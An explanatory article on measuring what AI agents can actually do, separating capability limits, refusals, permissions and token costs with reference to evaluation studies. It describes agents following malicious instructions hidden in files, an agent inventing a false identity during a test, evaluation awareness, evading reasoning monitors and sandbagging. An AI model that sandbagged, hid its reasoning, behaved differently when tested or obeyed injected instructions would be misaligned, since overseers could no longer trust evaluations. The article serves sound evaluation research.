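# Measuring the effective power of AI agents: capability limits, refusals, permissions and resource costs

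## What it means to say an AI agent can do something

An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and instructions that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. For example, a mid-sized manufacturer might use an agent for purchasing. The agent reads invoices, checks them against orders and deliveries, and pays suppliers through the company's bank. Suppose a $48,000 invoice falls due on the last day of the month and the supplier isn't paid.

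There are at least four explanations. The agent may lack the skill to work out what the company owes, because the invoice bundles several orders in a foreign currency. It may refuse because something in the invoice looks like fraud and the model's training leads it to decline such jobs. The refusal may also come from a filter, a separate program that blocks the payment order before it reaches the bank. The agent may lack authority, because the bank accepts payments from its account only up to $10,000. Or the job may exceed its budget of tokens, the small units of text developers use to measure and price a model's work. For example, matching the invoice against two years of delivery notes may use up the tokens the company allows for one invoice, so the run stops halfway.

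The bank statement looks the same in all four cases, but the company's chances of getting the agent to make the payment later differ a good deal. If only the payment limit stopped the agent, a clerk can fix that by raising the limit. If the agent lacked the skill, changing its settings won't help, though next year's model might. The reason matters just as much when the payment would have gone to a criminal, because it determines how much would have to change before the agent sent the money.

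Here, a barrier is anything that keeps an agent from taking an action, whether a capability limit, a refusal (by the model or a filter), a missing permission or a resource cost. An agent's effective power is what it can still do given all four. The term has no settled technical meaning, and researchers use the words needed to define it, especially "can", in several different senses.

### The agent and its surroundings

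Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list seven of the many ways computer scientists have defined agents. The first, from a 1995 textbook, is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They find four properties across the definitions: autonomy (acting without external direction), efficacy (having a causal effect on the environment), goal complexity, and generality across domains. An agent can have each property to a greater or lesser degree. Their scale for autonomy runs from A.0, a system that acts only as its principal (whoever it acts for) dictates, to A.5, a system that performs every task without oversight. A purchasing agent that handles most invoices alone but needs a person's input on the critical ones would be rated A.3.

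It also matters whether a claim about ability concerns a model, meaning the trained network itself, or a system. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues prefer to talk about systems, which include the standing instructions that developers place before a user's message and the databases from which the model can retrieve text, because these additions change what the whole can do. A model with no skill at cyberattacks may gain some when its standing instructions contain the manual for an attack tool. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define the model more narrowly, as the function that turns a string of tokens into scores for the next one, and treat prompts, sampling settings and filters as background conditions. They regard the choice as largely conventional, and allow that elaborate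 software chaining many model calls together may amount to a new model. For agents, which consist largely of such software, the system is the more useful unit.

Saying only that an agent "can" do something leaves out too much. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to identify the system (its version and whether someone has fine-tuned it) and its operational context (the means of access, the settings, the tools and the budget for running it).

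An action is a step the agent takes through one of its tools, such as a database query, an email or a payment order. An outcome, such as the supplier receiving the money, usually depends on other people and machines as well. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can act, such as a connection to the bank. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance in a given way. The bank connection may be technically able to carry a payment of $900,000 while company policy limits the agent to $9,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI failures might spread, points out that technical access can exceed authorization and that written restrictions work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them. "The agent has no permission" can therefore describe two different situations. The agent cannot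 make the payment if the bank rejects the order, but it can if a policy document forbids the payment and the bank would process it anyway.

### Trying and succeeding

The obvious test of whether a model can do something, which is to give it the task and look at the result, can mislead whether the model succeeds or fails. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It will occasionally produce a correct answer, but nobody would credit it with a skill. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model's answer is right only by coincidence. A failure can mislead because the same model may succeed under a different prompt.

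Harding and Sharadin's remedy borrows from a long philosophical debate about human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More fully, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which the following conditional holds reliably across a range of X-tasks: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. They call the first half of this conditional "trying", in a deliberately thin sense that requires no will or intention.

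Harding and Sharadin also offer a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. The purchasing agent, for example, should pay a different amount if the sum on the invoice changes, but not if the instruction is reworded. An agent that pays the correct $48,000 only because last month's invoice was for the same amount fails the test. Evaluators then discard the outputs that were not attempts and calculate how often the attempts succeeded. As Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, if a model tries on only a narrow range of the tasks, its success rate on those is weak evidence about the rest, and evaluators may have to examine the model's internal states instead.

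The account does a good job of separating refusal from incapacity. Developers commonly teach models to decline harmful requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's preferences between outputs. On this account, the training mostly doesn't change whether the model would succeed if it tried, but makes it try less often. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons for this view, including that the training changes the model little compared with earlier training and that a modest amount of later fine-tuning easily undoes it. The same distinction applies to prompting methods. Worked examples in a prompt make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

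Similarly, if a model could produce harmful outputs but a perfect filter stopped them all, the model would keep its general ability to produce them, but the model and filter together would lack it. The filter would only mask the model's ability, much as thick bubble wrap around a vase masks a person's ability to break it. A safety claim should specify whether it is about the model alone or the model with its filter.

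Refusal training could in principle be so thorough that no prompt gets the model to try a task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can do the task. Philosophers have pressed this objection against conditional accounts of human ability for decades, and Harding and Sharadin concede its force. They could repair the account by requiring that some action be practically open to the model, meaning that the model has an appreciable probability of taking it, and that by trying that action it would end up doing the task. Under this requirement, perfect refusal training does remove the ability. They treat the case as hypothetical. Whether we say the model "can" do the task matters little for effective power, because an action with a probability near zero adds almost nothing to what an agent can bring about.

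The account also needs some extending to cover agents. Harding and Sharadin developed it for models that take in and produce text, and they leave open what the test for trying should be when a language model is one component of a larger system. An agent may set out to pay an invoice and be repairing a spreadsheet ninety steps later. It is then partly a matter of judgement whether the run as a whole was "directed at" payment.

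A propensity is what a system tends to do under the conditions of real use, such as how often it tries a task or refuses one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the term broadly to include biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits and value alignment. More of a capability, such as skill at reading invoices, does no harm, but a propensity such as risk aversion can be too strong or too weak. The purchasing agent queries every invoice if it is too risk-averse, and pays fraudulent ones if it is not risk-averse enough. The battery therefore gives each test item an interval on a scale from −3 to +3, and a system does well when its propensity falls inside that interval. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), many existing evaluations mix propensity with capability or with refusal mechanisms when the test situations vary in difficulty. A low score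 on such a test could therefore reflect a lack of skill, a cautious disposition or a refusal mechanism.

### Why "did not" does not imply "could not"

The point that inaction proves little about ability has a precise form. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, starts from Coalition Logic, a formal language for what groups of agents can force to happen. A group C is able to ensure an outcome φ when it has some joint action that produces φ whatever everybody else does. Wang writes this as ⟨C⟩φ and defines inability as its negation:

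$$\text{C is unable to ensure } \varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \neg\langle C\rangle\varphi$$

A group C cannot ensure an outcome φ if, for every action open to C, the others have some response under which φ fails. This definition does not depend on what C actually did. A group may be able to ensure an outcome but choose something else, or it may aim at an outcome that none of its actions guarantees. An agent that left an invoice unpaid may therefore have been able to pay it, and paying one invoice does not show that the agent can be relied on to pay the next.

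Two agents may each be unable to ensure an outcome that they can ensure together. Suppose the company splits the purchasing work between two agents, and the bank releases money only if both approve. Neither agent can ensure the payment alone, since the other may withhold approval, but together they can. Wang proves this with a model that has the same structure. If the pair cannot ensure an outcome, however, neither member can ensure it alone. Testing agents one at a time and finding each harmless therefore does not show that they would be harmless together.

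A second problem is that an agent unable to *guarantee* an outcome may still bring it about often. If a fraudulent payment goes through only when the human checker is distracted, the agent has no action that ensures the payment and so counts as unable to make it, even if the company loses money this way every other week. Wang therefore warns against treating inability as a complete safety guarantee. Harding and Sharadin's term "reliably" raises a milder version of the same problem. They accept that the threshold should depend on the capability, since a single success may be cause for concern with some harmful ones. Probabilities describe such cases better than classifying the agent as able or unable.

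Wang also distinguishes "can" from "may", treating inability as a fact about strategic power and prohibition as a different sort of fact. The logic currently covers a single step of interaction and does not model limited resources, institutional prohibitions, or an agent's ignorance of its own abilities. It can express that the purchasing agent is unable to pay, but not which barrier was responsible.

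### From capability to effect

Sharkey and colleagues explain how an AI system's abilities lead to events by working backwards from its effects on the world, which are what matter to an auditor. Those effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, its propensities and the affordances available to it. Its capabilities and propensities depend on the structure inside the trained network. That structure is learned during training, so it depends on the computing power and data used. Decisions about security, deployment, the design of training runs and governance affect this chain at various points.

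Sharkey and colleagues use three terms to relate a system's capabilities to its affordances. *Absolute* capabilities are all the behaviours a system could show given any possible affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are those it could show with the affordances it has now. *Reachable* capabilities are the contextual ones plus those it could show after gaining further affordances from its present position. A chatbot that is saved on a disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual capabilities. Their example of a reachable capability is adding two six-digit numbers, for a model that cannot do this unaided but can browse the web to find a calculator.

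The purchasing agent illustrates all three kinds of capability. Its model may have the skill to fill in an international transfer, but without a bank connection it cannot make one today. If it can write to the finance department and somebody there will restore the connection on request, the transfer is within reach. Giving a system more affordances does not change its absolute capabilities but enlarges the other two sets. Conversely, a model training on a fixed body of text, with no access to anything else, may gain a great deal of absolute capability while all it can do at that moment is predict the next piece of text.

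Reachability is the part of the scheme that an inventory of access rights would miss, because the inventory lists what an agent's account can open today but not what the agent could obtain by asking a colleague. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe that a system without authority may still influence a person who has it.

The four barriers do not correspond exactly to this chain. Sharkey and colleagues count a model's refusals among its propensities, but treat filters as limits on affordances because filters work from outside the model. Money and computing time would presumably be affordances too, since they are resources in the environment. Cost arguably deserves its own heading, though, because prices can fall without any decision by the company, whereas somebody ordinarily has to change a permission. The general idea behind the chain also appears in regulation. CSET, a policy research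 centre at Georgetown University, reports that the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities and affordances, as well as capabilities, as sources of risk.

### Effective power

An AI agent's effective power is the set of actions and outcomes it can bring about, with their probabilities, given all the barriers it faces. It is close to reachable capability, but it excludes what the agent or a filter will refuse and what the budget will not cover, and it includes a probability for each item. To use invented numbers, the purchasing agent might have a 95 per cent chance of paying an ordinary invoice for $6,000, no chance of sending $48,000 by itself, and a 70 per cent chance of getting the $48,000 paid by making a good case to a manager. These figures hold for one system, one budget and one set of permissions. If any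 of these three changes, a new list is needed.

A payment limit constrains an agent whatever its goal, whereas a refusal stops a user who asks for an action. It is less clear how much protection refusals give when the agent takes the action unasked, as a step in another task. A refusal rate measured on requests is therefore evidence about the power users have through the agent, but only indirect evidence about what the agent might do unprompted.

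Sienicki and Sienicki use the phrase "effective power" too, and give it a formula:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

Here **c** stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for delegated authority, *k* for coordination with other systems, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They say that F is neither a calibrated scale nor a known function, so the formula works as a checklist. Capability, resources and authority match three of the barriers. Refusal has no symbol and would have to go under η, with the other controls, or perhaps under autonomy. Coordination is a useful addition, given how Wang's pairs of agents behave.

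Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's concept of efficacy is closer to effective power. They grade it by combining how much control an agent has within an environment with how consequential that environment is: simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment scores E.5. Limited control of a physical environment and intermediate control of a mediated one both score E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model may have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, which is also the main thing effective power is meant to capture. They offer the grades as rough initial guidance, and some agents are hard to classify. A purchasing agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve works in a mediated environment.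 If it pays through the bank directly, it spends real money with no person in between and without handling a tangible object, so it fits neither the mediated nor the physical category comfortably. A grade also doesn't show which outcomes the agent can produce or how likely each one is, and an overseer needs those details before raising a payment limit.

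## Finding out which barrier stopped an agent

Raising the purchasing agent's payment limit helps only if the limit stopped the payment. To find out, evaluators can read the record of the run and label the reason for the failure, or they can remove a barrier and run the task again. Reading the record takes much less work and is possible even for runs that ended months ago. Rerunning the task gives better evidence about causes, provided the evaluators remove barriers in combination as well as one at a time.

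### Labelling the reasons for failure

The transcript of an agent's run contains the instructions, the model's comments, and each tool call with its result. Labeling a long transcript requires a set of categories, and research on chatbots supplied one. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted the refusals in public training data for chat models into 16 categories. They count an answer as a refusal if it partly or completely declines to follow the instruction. "Should not" refusals concern safety, while "cannot" refusals concern obstacles such as missing information, the model's limitations, or a request for a picture from a model that only produces text. The researchers applied the scheme by hand to more than 8,600 examples.

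Their classification function takes the developer's standing instructions *S*, the user's input *I* and the model's output *O*, and returns a subset of the set of categories $\mathcal{C}$:

$$c: (S, I, O) \to 2^{\mathcal{C}}$$

The symbol $2^{\mathcal{C}}$ stands for the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{C}$, so an answer can receive several labels, or none if it isn't a refusal. Allowing several labels is sensible because an agent can claim an inability and refuse in the same sentence. For example, the purchasing agent might write that it can't verify a supplier and shouldn't pay an account that may be fraudulent. A single label would record only one of these. Even with both labels, we don't know whether the agent would have paid a supplier it could verify.

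An agent's run is also much longer than a chatbot's answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, published in October 2025, covers 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. The institute gave nine models 71 capture-the-flag tasks, cybersecurity exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text (the flag). Each model tried each task ten times. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

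The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once. For an older model, which the AI Security Institute calls B4, the pass rate was a poor measure of ability. About 30 per cent of B4's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95 per cent of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically typed this apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A scoring program would record these refusals only as wrong flags. The institute concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

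Other models started the task and then stopped. They claimed that it was impossible, asked the user for help, or told the user what to do next. The institute calls this an "eventual soft refusal", which is slightly misleading because the agent may have given up for reasons unrelated to safety or policy.

To count such messages, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4.1, to check each comment separately for a given statement, such as a claim that the task can't be solved with the information provided. This worked better than giving it whole transcripts. On ten unsolved tasks, three of the nine models made this claim, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60 per cent of their messages. Checking 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30. The researchers spot-checked the results but didn't validate them statistically, and they didn't give GPT-4.1 the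 models' hidden reasoning.

A plain keyword search also helped, finding a standard apology in 10 per cent of the transcripts of a model called B5 and a usage-policy flag in 31 per cent. Searching only for apologies would have missed most of the runs in which the developer's policy was invoked. Transcripts can expose false successes too. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI-enabled tools to find and fix cheating in the center's own tests.

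### When the stated reason is wrong

One model in the British study ended a failed attempt with a letter blaming its failure on a lack of access to the program files. The agent may have lacked access, or it may have overlooked the files. To find out which, someone has to check whether the files were there.

Such checks sometimes show that the agent was wrong about why it failed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government institutes from nine jurisdictions ran together, partly to learn how to judge agents. In one hacking task, an agent said it was running out of ideas and time, and gave up. According to the testers, four of ten attempts at that task failed because the instructions mistakenly referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py. On another task, both agents failed all ten times. At least one of those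 attempts failed because the agent's virtual machine couldn't find the web address of a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser.

A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40 per cent of one agent's failed runs and 13 per cent of the other's. The affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the faults don't explain every one of those failures. A missing internet connection limits what the agent can do in that environment, while a misnamed file is a defect in the test. An evaluator who blamed either on a lack of skill would underestimate the agent.

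Evaluators can test whether an agent names the true reason it can't complete a task if they build the obstacle themselves. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate household devices in response to spoken requests, pictures and sounds. A quarter of its 1,360 synthetic episodes and half of the 272 recorded with real people contain a request the agent can't fulfil. The device may not exist, it may already be at its limit (a fan running at 100 per cent can't go faster), or the requested timing may contradict itself. In one episode, a son wants the air in his room to be less humid, but no device there can lower the humidity.

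A language model then judges the agent's answer. To pass, the agent must clearly state that it can't or didn't carry out the request, and give the reason the researchers recorded for the episode. It must not claim to have done or scheduled any part of the job, and its factual claims must agree with what its tools returned.

This is a stricter standard than most pass rates, and it would be easy to apply to the purchasing agent. Testers could set a bank limit in some tasks and delete the invoice in others, then check which obstacle the agent reported. However, Jung and colleagues don't include safety refusals or missing permissions among their causes. They also count the infeasible requests in a general accuracy score, so readers can't tell how often an agent blamed the wrong obstacle. On that score, the best of 16 models reached 73.4 per cent and people reached 82.3 per cent.

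### Judging agents in the joint exercise

In the joint exercise, labelling was hard even though the only labels were "pass" and "fail". One strand tested two agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were innocent requests that the agent could easily handle unsafely, or that involved a file or web page with a malicious instruction hidden in it. People labelled every run, and two judge models labelled the runs separately.

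One judge model's verdicts differed from those of the human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's differed in 23 to 41 per cent. The models' verdicts were usually more lenient, but in Mandarin both models were stricter. Many disagreements concerned runs that stopped halfway. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judge models passed it because the harm was incomplete. In one case, a judge model's assessment stated that the agent had started the task but still classified the run as an "outright refusal". The annotators also disagreed with one another about whether some tasks were malicious, and some were quicker than others to declare a run impossible to assess.

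The French team found that the original prompt made the judge's job needlessly hard by requiring it to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. The team replaced this with a question about whether any tool calls had failed. The answer helps distinguish an agent that tried to do harm but was stopped by a technical fault from one that never tried.

The runs in Farsi show how a lack of skill can be mistaken for caution. On the tasks about sensitive information, the smaller agent passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team also found many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and the agents often left harmful tasks half-finished that they had completed in English. The team attributes the higher score to weaker skills, including a weaker ability to follow malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text. An agent that fails to understand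 such an instruction gets the same pass as one that recognises and ignores it. The team therefore expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

### Removing a barrier and running the task again

Evaluators can change one barrier, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent now succeeds, rather than inferring the cause of a failure from the transcript. To remove refusals, they can use a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training. To relax the cost barrier, they can raise the budget. To remove a permission barrier, they can grant the permission in a sealed test environment, such as a copy of the payment system in which orders move no real money. They can't remove a capability limit this way. If the agent still fails with the other barriers gone, that is good evidence of a capability limit, though the agent might still succeed with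 better prompting.

In the cybersecurity strand of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues ran two agents, Model E and Model F, on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Model E hit the limit in about 81 per cent of its failed runs, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely changed the success rate. The limit therefore did not explain most of these failures. Model E had used up its tokens without making progress, and in 55 per cent of its runs it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. A more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens, and the testers warn that a low limit could hide some of its skill.

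The same exercise shows that changing a barrier may not have the effect the evaluators intended. In another variation, the testers removed either the agents' tool for running Python programs or their tools for typing commands into the operating system, but left the underlying programs installed. The agents worked around this by starting Python from the command line or issuing system commands from inside a Python program. Success rates fell only slightly, but on an easier set of 79 tasks, removing the Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. The restriction on access had largely turned into an increase in resource use. The small drop in success doesn't show that the tools were unimportant, because the testers removed only one kind at a time and each could stand in for the other. An agent with neither would presumably have done much worse.

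### A worked example with two barriers

Barriers can also hide one another. Suppose the company wants to know what a fraudster could get out of its purchasing agent. Evaluators write 100 payment tasks and run them in a sealed copy of the company's systems under four settings, with these invented results:

| | Normal payment limit | Higher limit granted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in place | 20 | 25 |
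| Refusals removed | 20 | 60 |

This breakdown assumes that removing a barrier never turns a success into a failure. The agent completes 20 tasks whichever barriers the evaluators remove. The payment limit alone stops another 5, whose payments are too large but don't look suspicious. Another 35 involve payments that are both too large and suspicious, so the ordinary agent refuses them. The version without refusals sends the payment orders, but the bank rejects them. The remaining 40 tasks fail in every setting.

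Removing refusals alone gains nothing, and granting the higher limit alone gains 5 tasks. Doing both gains 40. The difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains is the interaction. Writing *v* for the number of successes, *R* for refusals removed and *P* for permission granted, we get:

$$v(R,P) - v(R) - v(P) + v(\varnothing) = 60 - 20 - 25 + 20 = 35$$

Single removals therefore explain 5 of the 40 extra successes, and the interaction accounts for 35.

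The company may still want to divide the 40 between the two barriers, and the answer depends on the order of removal. If the evaluators remove refusals first, that step gains 0 and the permission then gains 40. If they grant the permission first, it gains 5 and removing refusals then gains 35. Averaging over both orders gives:

$$\text{refusals: } \frac{0 + 35}{2} = 17.5 \qquad \text{permissions: } \frac{40 + 5}{2} = 22.5$$

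Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the barriers evenly and the shares add up to 40, but the limit's share of 22.5 doesn't predict what will happen if the company raises the limit. The agent can complete 5 more tasks if the refusals still hold, or 40 more if a fraudster has already found a way round them.

Reading the transcripts would give yet another answer. In the 35 doubly blocked tasks, the ordinary agent refuses before it sends anything to the bank, so the transcript shows the refusal but not the payment limit. A reader would expect removing refusals to produce 35 more successes, but a rerun without refusals would produce none. The evaluators might then make the opposite mistake and conclude that refusals prevent nothing.

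### What an untested combination can hide

Suppose the evaluators had skipped the setting with both barriers removed and got 20, 20 and 25 in the other three. If removing a barrier never hurts, the agent could complete anywhere from 25 to 100 tasks with both removed. In the example the true figure is 60, so 35 of the 60 tasks the agent can complete would be missing from the results. The evaluators might then wrongly report that the agent is weak and that neither barrier matters much.

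It is harder to find out what stopped an agent when several barriers block the same task. If a refusal, a payment limit and a small budget are each enough to block it, removing any one or two of them changes nothing. Testing every combination of *n* barriers, each present or absent, takes 2ⁿ settings, so three barriers need eight, and testing several budget levels adds more. Evaluators can save runs by testing early with every barrier removed. If that adds few successes, the settings in between can't add many either. If it adds a lot, the intermediate runs are worth doing.

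They also need to repeat the runs, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. On the easier set of tasks in the joint exercise, Model F's results varied between attempts in 57 per cent of tasks, and Model E's in 49 per cent. If the evaluators in the example run each task once per setting and treat the runs as independent, the gain from 20 to 25 has a standard error of about 6 tasks and could easily be due to chance. The interaction of 35 has a standard error of about 9, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

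An agent may behave differently in a sealed environment because it can tell that nothing is real. In the English-language fraud and leakage runs, the testers noticed at least two cases with one agent and five with the other. One agent invented a false identity and filed an official application with it, while advising that people should use such simulations responsibly. If agents refuse less often when they recognise a test, evaluators who grant a permission in a sealed environment may also weaken refusals, removing two barriers when they meant to remove one. The testers advise making simulated tools behave as much like the real ones as possible. Their own imitation of GitHub's search tool didn't accept the site's ordinary search syntax, which the agents kept trying to use.

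## Capability limits and how an inability is shown

If the purchasing agent still fails in a sealed copy of the company's systems, with its refusals removed, the bank limit lifted and plenty of tokens, it probably lacks the skill. Evaluators have to infer this from a number of failed runs, and decide whether the agent would also fail with a more skilled user, or over a thousand runs instead of thirty.

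### From a threat to a number

Suppose the company worries that a dishonest employee could have the agent forge delivery notes to get invoices for undelivered goods past the auditors. The evaluators first decide who might misuse the agent and what would count as harm. They then choose a measure of the risk, such as the number of forged notes the auditors accept each month. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this a risk metric and gives the example of the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into a company's code while the company is using the model.

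The evaluators can't measure the risk metric directly without letting the fraud happen, so they write proxy tasks that resemble the real job or contain easier parts of it. In this case, they might invent 30 orders, ask the agent to write a delivery note for each, mix these notes with genuine ones, and have an experienced auditor examine them all.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, compute or further training. The evaluators might show the agent genuine notes, give it software for editing scanned documents, and let it check its own drafts. They run each task several times, because results vary, and score each run by a rule they set beforehand. The rule should cover awkward cases, such as a note that passes only because the agent found the auditor's answer sheet.

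The last step is to infer the real risk from the test scores. Redwood includes this step in its definition of a capability evaluation, which has to produce a number at least as high as the score the model will reach on the risk metric in a particular deployment. If the test score is 3 forged notes out of 30, the evaluators still have to argue that real auditors are at least as careful as theirs, and that a real employee would get no more out of the agent than they did.

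### Why a success proves more than a failure

A system that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates this with a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of them. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original result therefore understated what the model could do by a factor of at least 14.

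A success proves a capability only if it is genuine, unlike the correct sum that Harding and Sharadin's model produced by always answering 57. Even a genuine success may not carry over to other work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model answering 60 per cent of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from that set.

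Expert predictions of what a model can't do are not a substitute for testing it. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a planted route for attackers, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute presents these results as the minimum the models can do.

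### What thirty failures rule out

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose it fails 30 times out of 30. To find the highest success rate still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the *p* at which 30 straight failures would have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

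$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

After 30 failures in 30 runs, the agent might still succeed almost one time in ten. When every run fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Getting that limit below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a success.

Whether a success rate of 9.5 per cent is low enough depends on how many attempts the user gets. An agent with that rate has an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts matter a great deal if the user can discard the failures, as a forger can discard bad drafts, and much less if the first failure alerts the auditors.

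The same calculation works for successes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at Zero Energy were independent, its 12 successes imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network, at 95 per cent confidence. Twelve successes can therefore establish an ability fairly firmly, but 12 failures would not rule out a success rate as high as 22 per cent.

The runs also have to be independent as evidence on the evaluators' question. Evaluators who run one order thirty times learn about that order, which may be unusually hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) account for this by giving each pairing of an AI and a task its own success rate, which varies around the average for tasks of similar difficulty. Runs of the same task are then correlated when we use them to estimate that average. If the correlation is 0.1 (an invented value), 30 failures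 on a single task are compatible with an average success rate of about 21 per cent on similar tasks. Evaluators with 30 runs therefore usually learn more about a general skill by trying 30 different orders once each than by trying one order 30 times.

More runs cannot make up for poor elicitation, because the bound applies only to the prompts, tools and budget the evaluators used. Thousands of runs with the original software would have measured GPT-4 Turbo's 5 per cent precisely, but they would not have shown that the model could reach 71 per cent.

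### Two uses of elicitation

To measure skill apart from refusals, evaluators often start with the helpful-only version of a model. The UK institute tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. OpenAI also gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one described as "railfree" (METR, 2026).

Redwood distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model by prompting it, adding tools or training it further. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation estimates the most harm the model might do if something in real use brought out dangerous behaviour that it hadn't shown in the test. For the purchasing agent, the first would estimate how good a forgery a dishonest employee could get from it, and the second how good a forgery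 it might produce unprompted, perhaps to hide its own mistake.

In both cases the evaluators use a substitute at least as dangerous as the person or model they are worried about. For a human adversary, the substitute is a red team, people who play the attacker. Redwood imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, so if they can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists presumably can't either. Assessing this kind of elicitation mostly means comparing the red team's labour and skill with the real attackers'.

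Finding a substitute for the model itself is harder. A helpful-only model may still perform below its ability because it retains some aversion to harmful tasks, or because it imitates a human approach when another would suit it better. Redwood argues that helpful-only training removes such habits when they appear across many tasks. For example, if developers include a few dangerous tasks in the training, a general aversion to harm should disappear. A habit that appears only on a few important tests could survive because it might never come up in training.

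### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers worry most about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on dangerous tasks to look safer than it is. Redwood suggests that developers can sometimes argue that sandbagging is unlikely. A model may be too weak to devise the strategy, and one that does devise it still has to fail convincingly. It would look suspicious if the model's performance dropped suddenly below the trend for models of its size, or if it failed easy questions while answering harder ones. These signs are less useful for unfamiliar skills, such as fooling a monitoring device, because nobody knows how well a model should perform on them.

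Redwood judged that the models of the time could barely reason about deception and weren't capable of targeted sandbagging, but that judgement is now dated. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. According to system card excerpts quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and found the newer model better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. These findings don't show that either company's evaluations were sandbagged, but they affect how much a review of a model's reasoning can establish. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped METR conclude the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. Such a review is weaker evidence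 if a model can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.

Developers can instead train the sandbagging away by fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks and rewarding good performance. They then measure it on tasks they held back. If the model loses reward by underperforming, training should weaken whatever makes it underperform. Redwood expects this will often work quickly, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule and training can remove refusals with very few examples.

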